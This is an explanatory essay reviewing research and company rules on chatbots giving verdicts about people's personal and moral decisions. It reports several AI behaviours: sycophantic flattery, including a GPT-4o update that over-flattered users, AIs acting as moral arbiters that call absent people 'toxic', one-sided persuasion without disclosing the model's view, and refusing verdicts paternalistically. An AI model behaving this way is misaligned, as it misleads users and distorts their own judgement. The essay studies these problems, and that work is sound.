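The replies differed as well as the label, because an LLM playing a human writes differently from one answering as itself. The LLM playing a human might share a story of its own where the ordinary chatbot would offer a plan, and people might then ask for less. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked separately at each person's second message, which followed only one reply. The gap remained, but even one reply can change what a person asks next. A cleaner test would show everyone the same replies and change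 only the label.

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask it to settle something. Each one-standard-deviation increase in warmth went with 55% higher odds of making at least one such request. The researchers did not vary warmth experimentally, so people who already relied on chatbots may have grown fonder of them as a result.

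### Flattering and challenging chatbots

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too much. It makes verdicts on personal questions particularly unreliable, because the question often reveals the answer the person hopes for. Suppose one employee writes, "I can't stand it here any more, should I quit?" and a colleague in the same position writes, "I know I'm lucky to have this job, but should I quit?" A sycophantic chatbot may tell the first to leave and the second to stay, based on the mood each expressed.

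Earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite found that sycophantic AI made people more certain and more extreme in their views without their noticing. After talking to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel, people were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues examined whether a chatbot's manner also affects how often people ask it for verdicts. They reanalysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people in the United States to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

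The difference was only about one message in a hundred, but it was statistically significant. It did not grow over the three weeks, so the experiment gives no sign that people became steadily more dependent on either chatbot.

People asked the challenging chatbot for verdicts just as often as the flattering one, so flattery can't be the whole cause. Perhaps people asked for verdicts because both chatbots took positions, or perhaps those whose chatbot disagreed with them pressed for a final answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it suggests that making a flattering chatbot argue back won't fix the problem.

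The test with two opposing grant reviews also works for a quarrel between partners. A designer can describe the same facts from each side and check whether the chatbot agrees with the narrator both times.

### When the AI judges people who aren't there

A person who asks about a partner or a manager gives the AI only one side of the story. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found conversations in which the AI acted as a "moral arbiter" anyway. It called people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them.

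The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone believing something false, making a value judgement that isn't really their own, or acting against their own values.

They illustrate these with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince the person that the land is only scrub. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment when they don't really believe that. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their position. Only the first is a factual error that someone else could check.

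Under this definition, asking for a verdict isn't harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose to defer to others, which becomes a problem only if they end up with beliefs, judgements or actions that don't fit the facts or their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers measured the *potential* for this harm.

The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so severe cases of people handing over their value judgements were rarer still. But these are shares of all conversations, including those about code or spreadsheets, and the rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, even a problem in one in 10,000 would affect 10,000 conversations daily.

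Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this was true of all three kinds. Yet some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the message appears can't reflect what happens after the user sends it.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models caused the increase. The mix of people who left ratings may also have changed.

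The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. They often train a *preference model* to predict which of two answers people would like better, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm. Cheng and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which confident verdicts earn good ratings, training makes them more common, and people come to expect them.

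### Getting models to give fewer verdicts

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of breaking this loop. They counted a reply as *oracular* if it supplied an interpretation, a decision or a script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising them to do one is oracular, with or without supporting facts. Describing what PhD programmes involve is not oracular, and neither is encouraging the person to think about why they want one.

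The simpler method was to tell the model what the user wanted. The researchers added one of three goals to each message, saying that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves, get the answer as quickly as possible, or build lasting understanding. The first goal made oracular replies significantly less common in all the models tested, and the second made them more common. Asking models to reason about the user's long-term goals without naming one did not work well enough.

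In another version, the model itself chose one of the three goals before replying. Three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose a fast answer as the user's goal 47% to 58% of the time, while four smaller open models chose it no more than 8% of the time. This may partly explain why the commercial models give more verdicts. A chatbot could ask users which goal they have instead of guessing.

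The second method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), changes the model itself by training it on pairs of answers to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a less oracular reply to each of 6,821 messages that had received oracular replies. They treated the new replies as preferred and the originals as rejected.

Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the model before training:

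margin = ln (new probability of preferred answer ÷ old probability) − ln (new probability of rejected answer ÷ old probability)

loss = −ln [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × margin))]

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the model becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.626. A small β lets the model move further from its original behaviour before additional changes do little to reduce the loss.

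DPO trains a model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate preference model. But the model can learn anything that tends to separate the two sets of answers. If Gemini's replies were also longer or gentler than the originals, the model may have picked up those traits too.

The researchers could use DPO only on the four open models, since they had no access to the commercial models' inner workings. DPO reduced oracular replies about as much as stating the user's goal did. For most designers, a sentence in the prompt is the obvious first step, because it takes almost no effort and they can remove it for users who want a verdict.

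### What fewer verdicts cost

Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of replies with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers much as a preference model does. Replies with fewer verdicts scored worse, and the changes that removed the most verdicts led to the lowest scores. For example, the retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the reward model scored as less helpful.

Cheng and colleagues blame this partly on the scoring, which rewards help that people can use immediately. They may be right, since the same kind of scoring could have encouraged verdicts. But a low score can also mean that an answer is worse, as when people ask a question about their life, get a question back and learn nothing from it.

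The researchers also showed 198 people pairs of answers, each made up of an oracular original answer and a non-oracular one from the retrained model. People preferred the retrained model's answer 46% of the time, significantly less than half, but chose it 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

The 7.5-point difference between the two questions was statistically significant, so people seem to judge answers differently when they think about forming their own view. But even by the standard that the retraining was meant to serve, people favoured the new answers only 53% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

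The drop in popularity was also small, since 46% is close to an even split. A company might accept that drop if it had evidence that people made decisions they were happier with. This study provides no such evidence, because the participants rated answers to questions from other people's conversations and were not making decisions of their own. The researchers also did not test whether less oracular replies lead people to ask for fewer verdicts.

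Cheng and colleagues warn that chatbots can encourage rumination because they will keep analysing whether a partner meant well for as long as the person keeps asking. Open-ended replies may carry this risk, since someone who has gone over the same quarrel for three evenings may not benefit from another list of possible interpretations.

### What developers' rules tell chatbots to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, and these distinguish contested public questions from decisions about the user's own life. A company serving people of all political views has an obvious reason to stay neutral on a public question such as whether to tighten gun control. When the user is making a personal decision, neutrality between the options may not be much help.

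In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the Model Spec's aim as helping users "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda. In August 2025, the company announced a more specific rule for ChatGPT. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give them an answer.

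OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is based on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

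When someone asks a chatbot for a verdict, giving one can conflict with concern for their agency, which may favour helping them choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on this conflict. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people in situations they did not anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

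OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. By the same reasoning, the model could respond to the job question by mentioning that the person has no savings, or by asking what they would miss. Refusing a verdict to someone who has thought about it and still wants one would be harder to justify, because the model would be deciding that the person doesn't mean what they say.

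On contested questions, the default is objectivity. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this as permission to take a side when asked. Arguing for a perspective on request is different from giving a verdict, because a user who asks for the best case for quitting knows that the reply will leave out the case for staying.

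Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The two companies ask for similar behaviour on contested political and moral questions. By default, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If someone asks for its view directly, it can decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. The constitution's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it if they thought about it.

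The companies' rules give different reasons for withholding a verdict on someone's life. OpenAI's August 2025 rule depended on the kind of question, so everyone who asked about a breakup would get the same treatment. The revised Model Spec gives more weight to what the user has asked for. Anthropic's test depends on what users would think of their own habits, which can differ between two people who send the same message. Of the 52 data donors, the 25 content with how much they used AI would probably pass that test, while many of the 23 who wanted to use it less might not.

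OpenAI is also reluctant to have the last word on such matters because, as it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it does not want to be "adjudicating morality". It also commits not to optimise for time on its service that doesn't benefit users. That commitment is relevant to open-ended conversations as well as to flattery, since a chatbot that never reaches a conclusion can keep someone talking for hours.

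Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively although OpenAI's rules prohibited it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" its revised rules either. A legal analysis quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* argued that the importance of Anthropic's document would depend on how far it "alters how a model behaves".

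Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. "Should I quit my job?" is a hard case when the person asks directly, seems upset and gives only three sentences of background.

Developers who build on these models can change most of OpenAI's rules, which are defaults. Someone making a career-advice app could state in the prompt that users want to work things out for themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did. They could then test the app with a few hundred realistic questions and count how many replies still tell the person what to do.

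## When a verdict serves people better

The 76% break-even point from the house-price experiment can't show whether an AI should tell someone to leave a job, because nobody can count the AI's mistakes on that kind of question. The case for a verdict has to rest on something else, such as what the person asked for or how little time they have. It also has to address the objection that someone who accepts a moral answer on another's word may be right without understanding why.

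### Taking a moral answer on trust

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to quit their job at a small charity a month before its biggest event. The chatbot says it would, so they stay. That may be the right decision, but if they don't know why leaving would be wrong, they can't tell whether the answer would change if the charity had already found a replacement or hadn't paid them since spring.

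Philosophers call an answer like this *moral testimony*. Accepting it without judging the matter for oneself is called *moral deference*. Few people mind relying on testimony about train times, but *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several reasons why moral questions might be different. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Deferring may damage a person's character. Or people may have reason to use their own *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong, which the charity worker lacks.

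Hills argued against relying on moral testimony in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that this goes too far. It accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad, and that people don't gain understanding by ignoring reliable advice. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) allows for a similar compromise. If people can't work out a moral answer without substantial sacrifice, deferring may almost always be the right choice, even though it would have been better to reach the answer themselves.

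Others defend deference more strongly. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that deference gives people true moral beliefs and seems to be a necessary part of moral education. Enoch (2014) also defends it in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. The abstract of *Moral Deference* presents the argument that we ought to minimise our risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so we are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert. If I would get a certain kind of question wrong 30% of the time and my adviser only 20%, insisting on my own judgement exposes other people to extra risk for the sake of my understanding.

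That argument works only if the adviser is more likely to be right, but subjective judgements have no error rates to compare. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that people are suspicious of moral deference because they are suspicious of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than they are. An AI seems to be a peer in this sense when it judges whether a well-meant compliment is sexist. It may still know more than the moderator about where a phrase comes from, or more than the charity worker about notice periods, and there is nothing odd about taking its word on those points.

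The debate doesn't give designers a settled rule against verdicts. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends moderate suspicion of moral testimony but rejects all the main explanations of it, including the one based on understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative and the listener does more than defer. If so, the chatbot could tell the charity worker to stay, then help them test the reasons against changed circumstances, such as the missing pay.

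### Arguments for giving an answer

People who ask for a verdict are often competent to weigh it. They know more about their own lives than the chatbot does, and they can treat its verdict as one opinion among several, as they would a friend's. Someone who does this isn't deferring to the chatbot, so the objection about moral testimony doesn't apply.

It's less clear how often people weigh advice in this way. A single sentence swayed many people in the trolley experiment, and even people who distrust AI may be swayed by it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

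Withholding an answer can also be paternalistic. Moral understanding is valuable, so people have a reason to think a question through, but that doesn't give a chatbot the right to make them do so. Someone may sensibly decide that the fair way to split a restaurant bill isn't worth much thought. Most of the data donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues wanted at least as much help with their own thinking as direction, but that doesn't justify refusing direction to someone who wants it now.

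There is more evidence for the charge of evasiveness. Declining to answer a factual question can create false balance, and an AI that declines to answer a contested one may still influence the person. *Advising or Convincing?* tested six models on 220 contested questions, first making them pick a side on each. In fresh conversations, a user then presented the question as a situation someone might face, mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking it through. The replies gave one-sided criticism of the user's position 46% of the time when the model had picked the opposite side, and 16% of the time when it had picked the same side. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

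The moral testimony objection applies even more strongly to a slanted discussion than to a verdict. People who defer to a verdict know that they are taking someone's word, while people who read a slanted discussion may think they reached the conclusion themselves. If a model consistently favours one side, it is more honest to state that view and label it as the model's. But a forced choice can produce an answer even when the model barely leans either way, and an AI that turned every slight leaning into a verdict would mislead people about how strongly it leans.

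Lack of time is a good argument for verdicts in a moderation queue. A moderator with two hundred reports can't consider three perspectives on each, and may decide worse without help than with a verdict. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* allows that deferring may be right when reaching an answer independently is a substantial burden, as it is here. The team can also do much of its thinking beforehand. If moderators have argued over the rule on backhanded compliments and understand it, the AI's verdict on a post only applies a judgement they have already made. Prior discussion doesn't help with a post the rule didn't anticipate.

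Consistency matters because forum members expect to be treated alike. Suppose a team of ten moderators is split 6 to 4 on a kind of post. If two members write identical posts and a randomly chosen moderator judges each one, the posts will get different decisions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Verdicts from a single AI could make these mismatches less common. But the view of four moderators would then never prevail, so the team should choose the rule openly instead of accepting whichever one the model applies. A member whose post is removed also deserves a reason, and a moderator who has only the AI's verdict can't give one.

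Finally, a verdict may help people who can't decide. If someone has compared two jobs for a month and still finds them equally good, more perspectives may only delay the decision. There may be little left to understand, and any choice may be better than none. Krügel and colleagues suspected that people in the trolley experiment welcomed advice because it offered relief. The chatbot should first check that the person isn't stuck over something they could find out, such as whether the second employer would let them work from home. It could then say that the two jobs look about equal on everything the person has mentioned, and pick one. Presenting that job as clearly superior would be misleading.

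### Whose reasons and whose decision

If an AI gives a verdict, people may care whether it shares their values, whether it reaches the decision they would, or both. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with no right answer, each involving a conflict between two values. The researchers assumed that each person favoured the option matching the value they had rated higher.

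For each dilemma, three chatbots gave confident advice. The table shows what they told someone who rated kindness to friends above achievement and had to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation. The last column shows how often, across all the dilemmas, participants picked each chatbot as the one they would want to ask.

| What the adviser shared with the person | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
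|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | You can keep the friendship going if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues compare it to a devil's advocate who argues in terms the person accepts. This approach might also help with the problem of moral testimony, since people can more easily grasp a reason that starts from something they already care about.

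The lead over the adviser that shared both was small, at less than one dilemma in eight. It may also have a simpler explanation, because the researchers inferred people's favoured decisions from the questionnaire rather than from their actual choices. Someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the "opposite" advice agreed with them. Participants also had to choose one of three advisers that all gave a verdict, so the result can't show that they preferred a verdict to a list of considerations.

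Participants then considered the same three advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close or screening job applicants, and this time they could refuse all of them. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, while drafting used different ones.

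Preferences also shifted towards the adviser that shared both its decision and its reasons, by 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only reasons. No adviser was then clearly the favourite. Perhaps people enjoy being challenged by an adviser they can ignore but want a delegate to decide as they would. However, the new tasks also differed in that participants did not see what the advisers would do and had to rely on their earlier impressions.

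Participants with stronger priorities among their values refused more often. Refusals made up 41% of drafting choices in the third of participants whose ratings of the competing values differed most, compared with 16% in the third whose ratings differed least. An adviser built on people's values may therefore appeal less to those with clearer priorities.

### Trust in ethical advice from an AI

People who object in principle to ethical advice from an AI can still like the advice it gives. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Given one example of Appiah's style, GPT-4 wrote an alternative reply to each dilemma. The dilemmas had no official right answers, and the researchers measured which advice people preferred.

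| What the 642 participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect a change in the question. The first group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others read two replies and said which was more useful to the reader. Someone can find an AI's reply more useful and still prefer to consult a person, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that reading the AI's advice changed people's minds. The comparison between the last two groups is clearer because they answered the same question. People chose the AI's reply about 7 percentage points less often when they knew which one it had written.

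On four dilemmas, people who read the AI's advice were less keen on the AI than the first group, who had not read it. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This is weak evidence, because the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and in only a handful of cases, but it suggests that people may value a plain answer to an everyday question.

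A good rating doesn't show that advice suits the person who follows it. In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Terwiesch said that Appiah attributed the results to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". Advice near that average will please many readers of a newspaper column, but it may be poor advice for someone with unusual values.

The moral theory behind the advice also affects trust. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI to be more utilitarian and trust it less when its advice is utilitarian. Someone who rejects a chatbot's verdict may be objecting to the reasoning they assume is behind it, which is a reason to state the values a recommendation depends on.

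### Speaking for a patient who no longer can

In *advance care planning*, people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. One common question is whether doctors should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. The answer depends heavily on what the patient values, and by the time doctors need it, the patient can't discuss it. Doctors couldn't learn what this patient wants from a balanced set of perspectives on CPR. If they get no answer, they may attempt CPR by default, even if the patient wouldn't have wanted it.

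Relatives usually speak for the patient, but they and other proxies misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026). Some people have nobody to ask. Six of the 15 people in the paper's workshops, all aged 40 or over, could not name a trusted proxy. Each participant trained an AI agent on their preferences and worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing about CPR.

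The agent and the participants agreed on 86.7% of decisions, which would be 65 out of 75 if everyone completed all five scenarios. Relatives are right about two-thirds of the time, but this difference doesn't show that the AI would be a better proxy. The participants had just told the agent what they wanted, while a relative may have to remember a conversation from years ago. Agreement can also be high without any insight into the individual. If 80% of people would refuse CPR in some scenario, an agent that always refused it would match 80% of them.

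The participants could state their own wishes, so there was at least something to check the agent against. Once a patient has lost that ability, nobody can confirm whether a preference recorded at 55 still holds at 75. People often treat the documents that record these preferences as final, and many don't know they can update them.

Participants imagined several roles for the AI. It could draw out their preferences, teach them by simulating scenarios, defend their recorded wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. The first two roles carry the least risk because the person can still correct the AI. In the other roles, the AI could give the doctor a recommendation with the patient's own words and the date of each statement. "She told me in March that she would not want CPR if she could no longer recognise her children" is testimony about a fact, and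 a doctor can rely on it much as they would on a relative's account. The doctor still has to judge whether the statement fits the present situation.

Human sign-off also has a practical advantage. Where the researchers ran the workshops, doctors must consider the patient's best interests and don't have to follow an advance care plan or a proxy's instructions on CPR. An AI agent that acted alone would therefore have more authority than the patient's daughter acting as proxy. People also refused to let an AI act for them in 38% of cases across tasks that included apologies and charitable donations, so many would presumably refuse to let it make decisions about CPR.

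### What could justify a recommendation

Designers need a way to tell a recommendation worth giving from one the AI produced more or less by accident. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose asking how widely a recommendation holds up when the situation varies. They call this its *epistemic warrant*.

They describe a decision as a choice between two options, *a* and *b*, in a context *S*. A *refinement* is a narrower case within *S*, and an *extension* is a broader or related case outside it. A recommendation has no warrant if it lacks support in *S*. It has conditional warrant if it is supported in *S* but fails under some reasonable refinement. It has basic warrant if it holds under every reasonable refinement but fails under some reasonable extension. It has strong warrant if it holds under every reasonable refinement and extension.

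Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour with four levels of test. The invented examples below involve a chatbot that advises someone to stay in a job until the end of the year instead of leaving now.

| Test | What changes | Example | Category if the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question again several times | No warrant |
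| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | Write "resign" for "quit", or put "leave now" first | No warrant |
| T2 | Details that narrow the case | Add that the person has a year's savings, or that their manager bullies them | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | Ask about leaving a voluntary role, or about people in that profession generally | Basic warrant |

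Advice that passes all four has strong warrant. Most advice about leaving a job probably has only conditional warrant. The chatbot could advise staying unless the person has savings or is being bullied, which would give them part of the understanding that a bare verdict leaves out. The charity worker could have learned from similar advice that the missing pay would change the answer.

A few repeats aren't enough for T0. If a model chooses "stay" on 80% of its runs, five runs will still all give the same answer about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33). Twenty runs will do so only about 1% of the time.

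Vardi and Sedoc checked the method against human judgments. For 23 of 24 sampled prompts, most human raters agreed on which level of test the change in wording belonged to. On 40 questions that experts had sorted by warrant in advance, average test ratings never fell as the experts' category rose for any of six models, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. On a separate set of 100 questions, people agreed with each other more when the tests assigned stronger warrant. This held for all seven models and was significant for six.

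Agreement among people is fair evidence that the method measures what it should, but it doesn't show that a recommendation is good. A model that always sided with the employer could pass every test. Vardi and Sedoc also leave "reasonable" undefined, so someone has to decide which refinements and extensions count, and a lenient choice can make weak advice look strong. The tests are therefore more useful for ruling out a verdict than for justifying one. A recommendation that changes when the options are reordered shouldn't reach the user as a verdict, however good its reasons seem.

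### Whether the answer survives rewording

Chatbots often fail a simple version of this test. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), by Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada, gives an example. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy, the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

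The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas like this one. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. These questions of value had no right answer, but the researchers could still compare the two answers to each trade-off. *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that the chatbots backed the plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new. For at least 36% of the trade-offs, support for the plan depended on whether it was already in place.

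Asking a different chatbot wouldn't have helped much, since the choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. The topic mattered more. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias, so designers have to test the questions their own users will ask.

Some of the difference could be reasonable. Repealing a policy can waste money already spent and upset people who have planned around it, and a careful human adviser might take that into account. If so, the change from "new" to "existing" belongs under T2, as a relevant detail, and the advice has conditional warrant instead of none. But the adviser should mention those drawbacks. If the chatbot discusses only birds and emissions, which are the same in both versions, it hasn't explained why its answer changed.

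This defence is harder to make when a model gives the same answer to opposite questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. LLMs tend to answer "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether they should stay on it instead of helping. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people also favour inaction, though less than the models do, and don't share the models' general tendency to answer "no".

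On a forum, an AI that tends to answer "no" could easily undermine the consistency that was supposed to justify giving verdicts. Suppose a filter automatically hides some reported posts and leaves others visible. Moderators then ask the AI "Should we restore this?" about the hidden posts and "Should we remove this?" about the rest. The AI will tend to confirm whatever the filter did, so two members who wrote the same backhanded compliment could be treated differently.

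To check for this, the designer can ask the AI both questions about a few dozen posts, keeping everything else the same. If the AI would neither remove nor restore a post, it has no verdict on that post. The system can give the moderator the relevant rule and past decisions instead, and give verdicts only on kinds of post where the two answers agree.
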